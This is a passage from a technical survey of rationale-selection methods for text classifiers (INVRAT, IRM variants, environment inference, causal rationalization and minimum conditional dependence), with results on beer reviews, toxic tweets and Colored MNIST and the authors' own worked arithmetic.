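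Balancing the labels is a separate problem. Chang and colleagues sampled equal numbers of positive and negative reviews within each environment. In their own two-environment example, 50% of labels are positive in the first environment and 58% in the second. Balancing the second one multiplies the odds of a positive label by 0.42 / 0.58, whatever the review contains. The table gives the probability that a positive text means a positive label, and that a negative text means a negative one (own arithmetic):

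| Text in the rationale | First environment | Second, before balancing | Second, after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell comment | 0.900 / 0.900 | 0.900 / 0.900 | 0.867 / 0.926 |
| Overall verdict | 0.900 / 0.900 | 0.926 / 0.867 | 0.900 / 0.900 |

After balancing, the verdict now satisfies the invariance constraint and the smell comment no longer does, so INVRAT would penalize the comment, which is a cause of the label, and accept the verdict, which is an effect. This happens only if the environments had different shares of positive labels before balancing and the comment does cause the label. If reviewers settle on a score first and then write the comment to match, the comment is an effect of the label, and balancing would make it invariant. It's hard to say which causal direction is right for beer reviews.

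### Environments for toxic language

*Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (Chuang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) applies INVRAT to toxicity detection, where classifiers tend to flag harmless tweets that mention a minority group, contain a swear word or use African American English (AAE). The dataset has about 32,000 toxic and 54,000 non-toxic tweets. All three INVRAT networks start from RoBERTa-base, a pretrained language model.

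They built two sets of environments and trained a separate model on each. The lexical set uses a handmade word list to divide tweets into four groups: those with inoffensive terms for minorities, offensive terms for minorities, other swear words, or none of these. The dialect set uses a topic model to classify tweets as AAE, white-aligned English, Hispanic or other. A program assigned the groups in both sets, so the method needed no new human annotation.

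The baselines were RoBERTa-base reading the whole tweet, and the same classifier after deletion of every word on the list. Chuang and colleagues report F1 for detecting toxic tweets rather than accuracy. The other columns are false positive rates, the percentage of non-toxic tweets in each group that the model flagged. All figures are means over three runs:

| Model | F1, all tweets | Minority terms | Offensive minority terms | Swear words | AAE |
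|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-text classifier | 91.7 | 8.4 | 81.0 | 63.4 | 16.9 |
| Listed words deleted | 90.9 | 18.3 | 78.6 | 61.7 | 18.7 |
| INVRAT, lexical | 91.0 | 3.4 | 76.2 | 61.1 | 19.6 |
| INVRAT, dialect | 91.0 | 3.4 | 71.4 | 57.9 | 14.0 |

INVRAT lowers F1 by 0.7 points and more than halves the false positives for minority terms. False positives for AAE rise from 16.9% to 19.6% with lexical environments but fall to 14.0% with dialect environments. This fits the second condition, because a split by vocabulary may not change how dialect relates to toxicity, and a feature isn't penalized if its relation to the label is the same in every environment. The changes for offensive minority terms mean little, because every figure in that column is consistent with a group of only 14 non-toxic test tweets. In a group that small, the gap between 81.0% and 71.4% would be one or two tweets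 (own arithmetic).

Surprisingly, the dialect environments did at least as well as the lexical ones even on the word groups. One reason may be that a lexical environment is a function of the words themselves. If the rationale contains the swear word, it already determines the tweet's environment, so the environment adds no information and the entropy gap is zero. If the selector drops the word, the environment adds information, because tweets with swear words are more often toxic. With perfect predictors, the lexical penalty would therefore push the selector to keep the words it was meant to remove. A short rationale reveals much less about a dialect label computed from the whole tweet.

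Both sets of environments produced the drop in false positive rate from 8.4% to 3.4%, which suggests that the choice of environment wasn't the main cause. Chuang and colleagues evaluated INVRAT at the checkpoint with the lowest false positive rate on development data, among those within 3% of the best F1, which favors the outcome they measure. They also had no RNP baseline without the penalty and no full-text classifier with it. F1 on tweets with minority terms fell from 90.1 to about 85.5, so the models must have missed more of the toxic tweets in that group. They attribute this fall to fluctuations in a small group and to labeling problems.

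Other methods did about as well on some of these measures. Chuang and colleagues list earlier results from Zhou and colleagues, who used a larger model, RoBERTa-large. Training on a filtered third of the tweets gave a false positive rate of 13.7% for AAE, with an F1 of 92.6. An ensemble method cut the false positive rate for swear words to 43.7%, far below INVRAT's, but its F1 was only 85.6.

The sample rationales also include a pattern that the penalty doesn't address. For tweets that are easy to recognize as harmless, the selector often selects nothing and the predictor outputs "non-toxic". Chuang and colleagues suggest that the words in such tweets have no stable link to the label. But an empty rationale contains no evidence about the tweet, so the predictor can only be relying on a correlation that the selector created between empty rationales and the non-toxic label.

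### A gradient in place of an entropy gap

INVRAT estimates its penalty by training an extra predictor, while IRM's penalty takes less computation. Arjovsky and colleagues found that the most obvious penalty, the distance between the shared classifier and the best classifier for each environment, is discontinuous at the invariant solution in their regression example. As the representation's weight on the spurious variable shrinks toward zero, the best classifier compensates with a coefficient that grows without limit.

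They instead let Φ be the entire predictor, multiply its output by a number w that stays fixed at 1, and penalize the slope of the loss with respect to w. This version is IRMv1:

min over Φ of Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w · Φ) at w = 1‖² ]

If the slope is zero in an environment, scaling the predictions slightly up or down would not lower the loss there. The penalty needs no extra network or inner optimization, but it checks only the overall scale of the predictions. INVRAT's environment-aware predictor can adjust its prediction for each rationale separately, so the entropy gap tests full conditional independence if the predictor is trained well enough.

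*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where the difference matters. The label Y and two features, X₁ and X₂, each take the value +1 or −1. X₁ matches the label 90% of the time in both training environments, while X₂ matches it 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other. With half the squared error as the loss, the best predictor from X₁ alone outputs 0.8 or −0.8 and has a loss of 0.18 in both environments.

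A predictor that uses X₂ can also satisfy the gradient constraint exactly. It outputs 0.956 when both features are positive and 0.294 when only X₁ is, and the signs of these outputs reverse when both features change sign. It is overconfident when the features agree and underconfident when they disagree, and the two errors cancel in both environments. IRM with this constraint selects it because its training losses are lower (0.15 and 0.17). If X₂ then matches the label only 10% of the time, the predictor's loss is 0.38, higher than the 0.28 from ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM). Adding any number of environments in which X₂ is wrong less than 28% of the time doesn't change which predictor IRM selects.

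INVRAT's constraint does not have this failure. When X₁ is positive and X₂ negative, the label is positive 69% of the time in one environment and 75% in the other, so a mask that keeps both features has a nonzero entropy gap. But the gap is only 0.0012 bits, and adding X₂ to the rationale lowers the loss by 0.086 bits. The selector would drop X₂ only if λ were above about 75 (own arithmetic), whereas Chuang and colleagues set it to 10.

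Raising λ creates a different problem. In a finite sample, the proportions never match exactly across environments, so even a causal feature has a small measured penalty. When Kamath and colleagues shifted the proportions in three environments by half a percentage point or less, only the predictor that always outputs zero satisfied the exact gradient constraint. The equivalent for a selector is an empty or uninformative rationale, which always has a gap of zero.

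Results in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) look like this collapse. They come from two versions of Colored MNIST, a set of red or green handwritten digits whose color predicts the label in training but is misleading in the test. One of the two training variants of IRMv1 had a loss of 0.69 on both versions, in both training and test. This is ln 2, the loss from always giving both labels equal probability. The other variant reduced the test loss on the second version to 0.47, compared with 0.24 for a model set up to use the right feature.

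Kamath and colleagues also describe a failure that does apply to masks. Two features can each satisfy the constraint in every environment, but one can still be the worse choice in new environments. In their example, each feature takes the values −1, 0 and 1, and predicts the label equally well whenever it is nonzero. The second feature is zero less often than the first in training, so it has a lower loss and the criterion selects it. But it may be zero far more often in new environments. In reviews, the second feature could be a kind of sentence that is equally reliable wherever it appears but is rare on another website. The entropy gap is zero for both features, so INVRAT would also select the second.

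The game version of IRM avoids the gradient. Its classifiers can be nonlinear, so it doesn't need the approximation that fails in the two-feature example. Ahuja and colleagues report accuracy similar to or better than IRMv1's, with much less variation between runs. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the game can find the invariant predictors without learning a representation. This is useful for prediction but not for rationalization, where the representation is the mask that people want to see.

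### How many environments are enough

INVRAT's experiments used two environments for beer and two for movies, and the toxic-language study used four. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) prove that IRM can need many more. They assume that the label comes first and shifts the means of two sets of normally distributed features. The shift is the same in every environment for the invariant features and varies by environment for the dₑ others. The model's input is a mixture of both sets. If the mixture is linear, IRM recovers the invariant features when there are more than dₑ environments, but with dₑ or fewer, its optimal solution relies on the features that vary by environment.

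A case with two spurious features, A and B, shows why. Suppose both have a variance of 1, and that for positive labels their averages are 3 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 3 in the second, with the signs reversed for negative labels. Neither feature alone has a stable link to the label. But their sum averages 4 for positive labels and -4 for negative labels in both environments, with the same variance, so the best classifier on the sum is the same in both. IRM can therefore use the sum. If a third environment reversed the signs of both averages, the classifier built on the sum would be wrong most of the time.

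A fixed mask can keep A, B or both, but it cannot pass on only their sum. If it keeps both, the best predictor weights A three times as heavily as B in one environment and B three times as heavily as A in the other, and this difference shows up in the entropy gap. Two environments can therefore be enough for fixed masks if they change every spurious feature's link to the label. Rosenfeld and colleagues distinguish their setting from earlier work on observed variables, for which formal guarantees exist.

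INVRAT's masks aren't fixed, though. The selector reads the whole review before it chooses, so it could compute A + B and encode the result for the predictor by selecting one of two neutral words. Nothing in the experiments suggests that the selector does this, but the theorems for fixed masks don't rule it out.

Rosenfeld and colleagues' result for nonlinear mixtures applies more directly to a selector. They construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features on inputs close to the training environments and all the features everywhere else. With many spurious features, almost all training data fall in the first region, so the penalty is close to zero and the predictor looks invariant. On a sufficiently different test environment, almost all inputs fall in the second region and the predictor behaves like ordinary ERM. If the spurious correlations have reversed strongly enough there,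 it is wrong more than 97% of the time, minus a small correction. A selector could follow the same rule, choosing the smell sentence in familiar reviews and the palate sentence in unfamiliar ones, and an entropy gap measured on training reviews wouldn't detect it. The proof shows that such predictors exist and score well, but it doesn't show that gradient descent finds them. Still, a low penalty in training doesn't guarantee invariance on data that differ a lot from the training environments, which is where people want it most.

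### Doing without environment labels

Most text datasets have no environment labels, so several methods try to infer them. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), by Creager and colleagues (2021), trains an ordinary model, uses it to divide the data into environments, then applies an invariance method to them. This works only if the first model relies on the spurious feature. Heterogeneous risk minimization instead relies on spurious features differing more between clusters of the data than causal features do.

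Lin and colleagues prove that no method can, in general, identify the invariant feature from inputs and labels alone. Suppose X₁ matches the label 75% of the time and X₂ matches it 85% of the time in the pooled data. X₁ may be the cause of the label, with X₂ a spurious effect that matches the label 80% of the time in one hidden environment and 90% in the other. Or X₂ may be the cause, with X₁ a spurious effect that matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. Both cases produce the same pooled data, so any algorithm that chooses the right feature in one must choose the wrong feature in the other. The argument doesn't depend on the model, so it holds for selectors too.

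They tested this with Colored MNIST, in which the digit's shape is causal, and with a version in which the color is causal. The figures are test accuracies after the spurious correlation has reversed:

| Method | Shape is causal | Color is causal |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, inferred environments | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL matches IRM on the first dataset. On the second, the ordinary ERM model relies mainly on the causal feature, so ERM does well and EIIL fails badly. Inferring environments this way assumes that the easiest feature to learn is spurious. That assumption is reasonable for planted commas but less clearly so for beer reviews, where a sentence containing "smells wonderful" is about as easy to learn from as anything else in the review.

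*ZIN* uses extra information about each example, such as its date or location. A network learns to sort examples into environments from this information alone so as to make the invariance penalty as large as possible, while the main model is trained to keep the penalty small. The extra information must not be a cause or an effect of the label. In a test on photographs of faces, the task was to predict smiling, with gender as the spurious feature. Accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6% for ERM. *ZIN* did no better than ERM with one extra attribute, but reached 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM with the true gender labels reached 75.0%.

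The accuracy of *ZIN* depends on the choice of variable. When classifying land from satellite data on a new continent, it reached 66.1% accuracy with location but 62.5% with climate, below EIIL's 64.8%. Lin and colleagues explain that climate directly helps predict the type of land and so violates their first condition. Beer reviews also include possible variables, such as the date, the brewery and the reviewer. The reviewer is a poor choice, because some people give higher scores than others for the same smell. Even the brand, which Chang and colleagues suggest, would fail if a famous name raised the smell score directly.

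### Penalties and large networks

Even with good environments, an invariance penalty may not improve on careful ordinary training. Kamath and colleagues cite *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), in which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that ERM with current models and data augmentation matched the state of the art on new domains. That comparison covers classifiers that read the whole input, so it doesn't settle the question for rationales. Kamath and colleagues also note that nobody has a principled way to choose λ, and that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings for Colored MNIST using a score that included test accuracy. When Kamath and colleagues drew the settings at random for both methods, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM on the original Colored MNIST, but the two did about equally well on a version built like Kamath and colleagues' two-feature example.

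Lin and colleagues cite reports that IRM works less well with large networks, and earlier work that attributes most of the problem to overfitting. A network that fits every training example perfectly has almost no loss in any environment, so there is nothing left to penalize. Lin and colleagues mention forcing the network to be sparse or reweighting the training examples as responses. INVRAT has the same weakness, because a ten-word rationale is usually unique to its review. If both predictors can memorize the training rationales, both losses approach zero and so does the gap between them, whatever text the selector has chosen. Measuring the gap on reviews that the predictors haven't trained on would avoid this, but those reviews would also need environment labels.

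## Scoring tokens by necessity and sufficiency

INVRAT needs environments that differ in the right way, and few text datasets have them. *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposes causal rationalization, which trains on a single environment. It hides selected tokens one at a time and measures how far the probability of the correct label falls. Training then rewards the selector for choosing tokens whose removal lowers that probability a lot. The justification comes from a theory of what it means for one event to cause another.

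### Necessary and sufficient causes

Judea Pearl defined three probabilities of causation in 1999. Suppose the label indicates whether a beer's smell is bad, and the word being scored is "stale".

- The probability of necessity (PN) concerns reviews that contain the word and have a negative label. It is the probability that the label would not have been negative without the word. If "stale" is the only remark about smell, it is probably necessary. If the reviewer also mentions wet cardboard, it probably isn't.
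- The probability of sufficiency (PS) concerns reviews that have neither the word nor the negative label. It is the probability that adding the word would make the label negative. A remark that the beer smells stale would probably do so. A remark that it was cheap would not, even if cheap beers often smell bad.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the probability that the label would respond both ways, being negative with the word and not negative without it.

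Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, apply these ideas to the features that a network learns. In their example, photographs are labeled by whether they show a dog. Grass often appears in photographs of dogs, but it is not sufficient for the label, because adding grass to a photograph doesn't add a dog. A feature that requires both a dog's face and four legs is sufficient but not necessary, because removing a leg turns the feature off while the photograph still shows a dog. Wang and Jordan therefore use PS to measure whether a feature is spurious, and PN to measure whether it includes anything redundant.

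Nobody can observe PNS directly, because each review either contains the word or doesn't. But data can limit its value. Write x for the word being present, x′ for its absence, y for a negative label and y′ for any other label. If no hidden cause affects both the word and the label, the limits that Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive are

max[0, P(y | x) − P(y | x′)] ≤ PNS ≤ min[P(y | x), P(y′ | x′)]

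If 90% of reviews with the word have a negative label and 40% of those without it do, PNS is between 0.5 and 0.6. The range exists because some reviews might have a negative label only when the word is absent. If there are no such reviews, a condition called monotonicity, PNS is exactly 0.5. These bounds apply to causes and outcomes with two values. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) derives bounds for those with more than two, such as star ratings.

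### The score for one token

Zhang and colleagues start from a model of how labels arise. With m for the mask, as before, and N for random noise, the model is

X = f(N_X), m = g(X, N_m), Y = h(m ⊙ X, N_Y)

They describe a labeler who reads a beer review, marks the words that matter, and then uses the marked words to choose the label. Here m is the labeler's mask, g is the true selector, and h is the true predictor.

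The score of a selected token j is a conditional version of PNS. It is the probability that the label is y with token j selected and something else with token j hidden, while the text and the rest of the mask stay the same. Calculating it from data takes three assumptions:

1. Consistency: if the labeler's mask happens to be m, the label is the one that would result from setting the mask to m.
2. Ignorability: once the text is known, the mask is independent of the labels that would result from selecting or hiding token j. In most causal studies, this assumption rules out hidden common causes.
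3. Monotonicity: hiding a selected token never turns a wrong label into the right one.

Under all three, the score equals

P(Y = y | token j selected, other selections, X) − P(Y = y | token j hidden, other selections, X)

Monotonicity is hard to defend for real text. In "smells wonderful, if you like wet dogs", hiding "wonderful" makes the correct negative label easier to predict. Zhang and colleagues therefore drop the assumption and use the larger of zero and this difference, which is a lower bound on the score. The bound holds because, for any two events, the probability that both happen is at least the sum of their probabilities minus one. Here the events are "the label is y with the token" and "the label is not y without it".

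The score of a whole rationale is the geometric mean of its tokens' scores. A more direct definition would compare the rationale with every version that hides some of its tokens, but r tokens have 2ʳ − 1 such versions, while hiding one token at a time takes only r comparisons. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this shortcut is valid only under certain conditions on how words interact, for example that they don't interact at all. The phrase "not stale" violates that condition because "not" reverses the meaning of "stale".

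### Training with the score

The algorithm adds the score to an ordinary select-then-predict model. For each review in a training batch:

1. The selector samples a mask with Gumbel-softmax, and the predictor gives a probability to the correct label.
2. The algorithm draws a random subset of the selected tokens, equal in number to 5% of the text's length.
3. For each token in the subset, it hides that token alone and runs the predictor again.
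4. The fall in the correct label's probability is the token's estimated score, sⱼ. If the probability rises, the lower bound is zero.

Selector and predictor are then updated together to reduce

L(y, ŷ) + λ δ(m) − μ × (average of log(sⱼ + c) over the subset)

Here L is the cross-entropy loss, δ(m) penalizes long rationales, and the last part is the causal term. Zhang and colleagues set μ to 0.1 and c to 1.

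Take the sentence "The beer smells stale and its head fades quickly", with a negative smell label. Suppose that the selector picks "smells", "stale" and "fades", and that all three fall in the random subset. The probabilities in this table are invented:

| Hidden token | Probability of "negative" | Score | log(score + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | – | – |
| "smells" | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.058 |
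| "stale" | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.300 |
| "fades" | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

The average of the last column is about 0.12, so the causal term lowers the loss by 0.012. The cross-entropy for the same sentence is −log 0.90, or 0.105. The selector could lower the loss further by replacing "fades" with a word whose removal matters.

The constant c prevents a logarithm of zero, but its value also seems to affect the optimization, although Zhang and colleagues write that it doesn't. The geometric mean of the three scores above is zero because of "fades", and with a very small c, one useless token would similarly dominate the term. With c = 1, the logarithm is nearly a straight line over the possible scores, so training rewards something close to their ordinary average, and a useless token has little effect. The term can also lower the loss by at most 0.1 × log 2, or 0.069.

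### Whose probabilities are they?

The theorem is about the probability of the label, but the algorithm takes its probabilities from the trained predictor. If the predictor has learned that beers with a fading head tend to smell bad, hiding "fades" might lower its predicted probability of a bad smell from 0.90 to 0.65. The word would then score 0.25 and look fairly necessary, although deleting it would not change anyone's opinion of the smell. The causal term may encourage this, because it also updates the predictor, which can raise a token's score by depending on it more.

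A perfect predictor would solve only part of the problem. Return to the beer example in which a hidden quality affects both the smell comment and the taste comment, and each link holds with probability 0.9. Add the overall verdict from Chang and colleagues' example, which is an effect of the smell label and agrees with it 90% of the time. Treat each comment as a single token, and let every comment and the label be positive (own arithmetic):

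| Rationale | Hidden comment | Probability of the label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | Taste | 0.756 → 0.500 | 0.256 |
| Smell and taste | Taste | 0.900 → 0.900 | 0 |
| Smell and taste | Smell | 0.900 → 0.756 | 0.144 |
| Smell and verdict | Verdict | 0.988 → 0.900 | 0.088 |
| Smell and verdict | Smell | 0.988 → 0.900 | 0.088 |

The score works well when the rationale contains both the smell and taste comments. The taste comment adds nothing once the smell comment is known, so it scores zero. Zhang and colleagues' simulation has the same structure, with a label that depends on two features and a third feature that is a noisy copy of the first. Of the subsets they compared, the two true causes had the highest average score, both on data like the training data and on data with a changed distribution.

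The other rows are less encouraging. A selector that has settled on the taste comment alone still scores 0.256. The smell comment alone would score 0.4, but the selector has to find it first, so the local optimum that traps RNP remains. The verdict also scores 0.4, because the calculation uses only conditional probabilities, which don't distinguish a cause from an effect. This fits Lin and colleagues' proof that inputs and labels alone can't, in general, identify the invariant feature. Identifying it requires information from outside the data, which in causal rationalization is the story about the labeler.

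Wang and Jordan's version of the score handles the taste comment better. They fit a statistical model to the inputs to infer the hidden common cause, then compare cases in which that cause is the same. Among good beers, the smell label is positive with probability 0.82 whether the taste comment is positive or negative, so the taste comment would score zero even on its own (own arithmetic). This version requires three extra conditions: the inputs must reveal the common cause, the features must still vary once it is known, and every combination of feature values must be possible. If a spurious feature and a causal one always occur together, the method rejects both. Zhang and colleagues describe their assumptions as more relaxed, but the taste comment scores 0.256 under their version because it leaves out the common cause.

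There is some evidence that the stricter version works on text, though with lower accuracy on ordinary test data. Wang and Jordan compared it with logistic regression on word counts. On Kindle reviews, their method was 61.8% accurate on ordinary test data and 57.2% on counterfactual test data. Logistic regression was 85.0% accurate on the ordinary data and 46.8% on the counterfactual data.

### Ignorability when the selector reads the text

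Zhang and colleagues explain ignorability as the assumption that the text already contains all the relevant information. A selector satisfies this assumption easily. If the mask is a function of the text, fixing the text makes the mask constant, and a constant is independent of everything. But then no review appears with token j hidden, so there is no data for estimating the second probability in the formula.

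Sampling the masks at random avoids this problem because the same review now appears with different masks. But its label never changes, because the reviewer gave the score before any selector existed. With the text held fixed, the real label is equally probable whether token j is selected or hidden, so every token's true score is zero. The score can be nonzero only if m is the labeler's own mask, which the training data don't include. The labeler story also fits BeerAdvocate poorly, since each rating came from the person who wrote the review and had tasted the beer.

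The score is better understood as a measure of what the predictor depends on. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) explicitly defines the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency for a model's output. These are useful for checking whether an explanation is faithful, but they don't establish what caused the label.

How much the two differ depends on the predictor. In an extreme case from *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues trained a predictor on a random-looking 10% of each beer review. It reached about 95% training accuracy for aroma, while a classifier trained on full reviews got only about 58% from the same fragments, so they contained little real sentiment. The predictor trained on fragments did much worse on validation reviews, but the causal term uses training reviews, where its probabilities would make meaningless tokens look important.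 Pretrained networks may add to the problem, and Zhang and colleagues use BERT for both selector and predictor. In an example from *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025), a BERT classifier trained on appearance still predicted correctly from the aroma and palate text, while a smaller recurrent network did not.

### Results on beer reviews

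Zhang and colleagues tested the method on beer reviews of up to 120 tokens, with between 9,592 and 15,932 training reviews per aspect and 200 test reviews. At test time each model selects the top 10% of tokens. The most informative baseline is VIB, a variational information bottleneck model with the same length penalty and no causal term. The table gives F1 against the human annotations, in percent, as means over five runs with standard deviations in brackets:

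| Model | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 20.0 (1.5) | 27.6 (4.3) | 22.8 (4.9) |
| VIB | 26.8 (2.0) | 30.1 (1.0) | 23.6 (2.4) |
| Causal rationalization | 28.0 (1.2) | 39.0 (4.1) | 26.5 (1.2) |
| VIB, with continuity penalty | 32.9 (2.1) | 37.7 (2.8) | 35.2 (2.8) |
| Causal rationalization, with continuity penalty | 39.0 (1.5) | 49.1 (2.8) | 38.1 (2.1) |

The causal term raises F1 by almost nine points for aroma but by only 1.2 points for appearance, which is less than the variation between runs. For appearance and palate, having VIB select unbroken stretches of text helps much more than the causal term does. All the scores are also far below the maximum possible when selecting 10% of the tokens. Annotated passages make up about 16% of an aroma review, so a perfect selection would have an F1 of about 77% (own arithmetic).

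The causal term may not be responsible for the gains. Liu and colleagues argued in 2024 that penalties of this kind, like INVRAT's, need careful weighting. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that results hardly changed for μ between 0.01 and 1. At 0.01 the term can lower the loss by at most 0.007, so either so small a change is enough or some other difference from VIB matters.

A second experiment adapts Chang and colleagues' planted punctuation. Each training and validation review begins with an added comma or period that matches the label 80% of the time, while the test reviews have no added marks. The table shows how often each model selected the injected mark in validation reviews, and its accuracy on the test reviews, all in percent. FR, or folded rationalization, is a model whose selector and predictor share one encoder:

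| Model | Aroma, mark selected | Aroma, accuracy | Palate, mark selected | Palate, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 97.4 | 79.0 | 55.7 | 72.0 |
| VIB | 97.6 | 80.2 | 23.2 | 75.2 |
| FR | 41.2 | 84.5 | 11.6 | 76.2 |
| Causal rationalization | 37.9 | 85.0 | 3.0 | 73.0 |

With the causal term, the selector picks the mark much less often than VIB does. But it still picks more than a third of the marks in the aroma reviews, and FR, which has no causal term, does nearly as well there, as does INVRAT at 40.3%. For palate, causal rationalization selects the fewest marks but is less accurate than VIB and FR. The palate results therefore don't support the idea that avoiding the marks improves accuracy, though the 2.2-point gap to VIB is only about four of the 200 test reviews, too small to show that it hurts.

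The theory doesn't really explain the improvement either. Suppose the opinion words alone identify the label with probability 0.85, and the mark's errors are independent of theirs. A mark that agrees with them raises the probability to 0.96, so even a perfect predictor would give the mark a score of 0.11 (own arithmetic), and the causal term would reward keeping it. The improvement may instead come from averaging the term over tokens. When the predictor relies on a single mark, the other selected tokens score close to zero, so selecting several useful opinion words may produce a higher average.

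The models' own scores also don't track how well they avoid the injected marks. On the ordinary beer reviews, causal rationalization had the highest estimated score for every aspect, as expected, since it is trained for this. FR had the lowest, yet it selected far fewer injected marks than RNP or VIB. Zhang and colleagues suggest that FR selects tokens more conservatively, missing some necessary ones while avoiding spurious ones, and they accept that the score is not the only indicator of performance. They also find that the score falls as the rationale gets longer, because each token matters less when more of the others are visible, so comparisons make sense only at the same length. For the same reason, the score can miss a word's importance when another word gives equally good evidence. If a reviewer calls the smell both stale and rancid, removing either word may barely change the prediction.

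### Cost and longer texts

Each hidden token requires another run of the predictor during training. With the 5% setting, a 90-token beer review needs four or five extra runs, and a hotel review of average length, about 709 tokens, needs around 35 (own arithmetic). Once trained, the model needs no extra runs. Zhang and colleagues name the extra training runs as their main limitation and say that the method doesn't scale well to long texts. In the 2024 paper, Liu and colleagues call the method feasible only for very short texts.

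Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the hotel reviews, where its F1 for the location aspect was 36.9%, against 35.3% for VIB, but VIB's standard deviation was 4.7 points. They also used it to identify patients with geographic atrophy, an eye disease, from the medical claims of 40,000 patients. The area under the curve, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, was 84.3%, against 84.0% for VIB. The claims have no annotated rationales, so the case that the selected diagnoses are more clinically meaningful rests on a few examples. For future work, Zhang and colleagues propose scoring clauses or sentences instead of tokens, which would need fewer runs and would keep "not" and "stale" together.

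## Testing whether the unselected text still carries information about the label

Causal rationalization hides tokens one at a time, which is slow for long texts. In 2023, Liu and colleagues proposed minimum conditional dependence (MCD), which judges the whole rationale at once. If reading the rest of the text changes a prediction made from the rationale alone, the rationale is missing something that matters. MCD therefore trains the selector to choose a rationale that leaves no further information about the label in the rest of the text. It needs no environment labels, and the only extra work for the predictor is to read the full text as well as the rationale.

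### Forks, chains and colliders

MCD relies on d-separation, a rule for finding out from a causal graph which variables are independent once others are known. Variables can be correlated only if a path connects them, and a path can run through a variable in three ways:

- **Fork**, T ← U → S. A beer's quality, U, affects both the taste comment, T, and the smell comment, S. The comments are correlated, but once we know the quality, neither tells us anything more about the other.
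- **Chain**, U → S → Y. The quality affects the smell label, Y, only through the smell comment. Once we know the comment, the quality tells us nothing more about the label.
- **Collider**, A → C ← B. Here the rule reverses: A and B are independent until we know C.

For example, suppose taste and smell are unrelated, each is good half the time, and a shop stocks a beer only if both are good. Across all beers, knowing the taste doesn't help predict the smell. Among the beers the shop rejects, however, one in three smells good, but none of the rejected beers that taste good also smell good (own arithmetic). Taste and smell therefore become correlated once we know the shop's decision.

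A set of known variables blocks a path if it contains the middle variable of a fork or chain on that path. It also blocks a path that has a collider if the set contains neither the collider nor anything the collider affects. If the set blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given the set. In the beer example, the only path from the taste comment to the smell label is T ← U → S → Y. The dataset doesn't record U, but it does record S, which is enough to block the path.

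### The MCD theorem and its loss

Write Z for the rationale and X₋Z for the unselected text. Liu and colleagues assume that the label has no effect on any part of the input. Under this assumption, they prove that

Z contains every direct cause of Y in the text ⟺ Z d-separates Y from X₋Z

If Z leaves out a direct cause, an arrow runs directly from that cause to Y, so Z cannot block it. This direction holds even without the assumption. Conversely, suppose Z contains all the direct causes, and take any path from an unselected word to Y. If the last arrow points at Y, the path passes through a direct cause, which is in Z and blocks it. If the last arrow points away from Y, the path can stay open only if Y affects some part of the text, which contradicts the assumption.

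Liu and colleagues consider the assumption natural for most datasets, because annotators usually label a text after someone has written it. They name two exceptions: Colored MNIST, where researchers color the digits after labeling them, and time series in which earlier labels affect how people collect later data. Their proof also assumes that every direct cause of the label is in the text. If a brewery's reputation directly raised the smell score, the taste comment would still help predict the score after we had read the smell comment, because it would carry information about the reputation.

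The theorem also allows Z to contain irrelevant text. Selecting the full review always satisfies the theorem's condition, so MCD still depends on a length penalty.

To turn independence into a loss, Liu and colleagues use the fact that Y is independent of X₋Z given Z exactly when P(Y | Z) = P(Y | X). The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

KL(P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | Z))

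Neither distribution is known, so one predictor estimates both. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The predictor reads the full review and the rationale separately, and learns to lower its cross-entropy on both. This step sends no gradient from either cross-entropy to the selector.
2. With the predictor frozen, the selector learns to lower the divergence between the predictor's two outputs, plus the length and continuity penalties.

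RNP's selector learns from the label. MCD's selector instead learns to match what the predictor would have said after reading everything.

### The same optimum as mutual information

Average the MCD loss over all reviews, assuming exact probabilities (own derivation):

E[KL(P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | Z))] = E[log P(Y | X) − log P(Y | Z)]
= H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X)
= I(Y; X) − I(Y; Z)

The dataset fixes I(Y; X), so minimizing the MCD loss is the same as maximizing I(Y; Z), which is the MMI criterion. With the same length limit, both criteria have the same best rationale. Liu and colleagues present MCD as an alternative to MMI and don't mention this equivalence. They don't mention it in their detailed 2024 comparison of MCD with its successor either, although they do describe MCD as a revision of MMI. In the 2023 paper, they also suggest mutual information as another way to measure dependence. That version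 would minimize I(Y; X₋Z | Z), which equals the MCD loss by the chain rule for mutual information.

Any advantage of MCD over RNP must therefore come from how it estimates the probabilities or how it trains. One likely source is that MCD also trains its predictor on the full text. RNP's predictor never learns to use smell comments if the selector settles on taste, whereas MCD's predictor is trained on them throughout, so the selector's loss should fall sooner when it selects one. The selector's target is also less noisy in MCD. In the beer example, one in ten positive smell comments comes with a negative label, and in those reviews RNP's loss pushes the selector away from the right text. MCD compares the rationale's prediction with the full-text prediction, which is about 0.9 whichever label the review has.

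Two of the experiments fit this explanation. In one, Liu and colleagues replaced the divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, for which the identity doesn't hold. Across three aspects and three rationale lengths, F1 rose in five cases and fell in four, by up to 6.6 points. This version still beat every earlier method in the comparison in all nine cases, so MCD's lead doesn't seem to depend on the exact formula.

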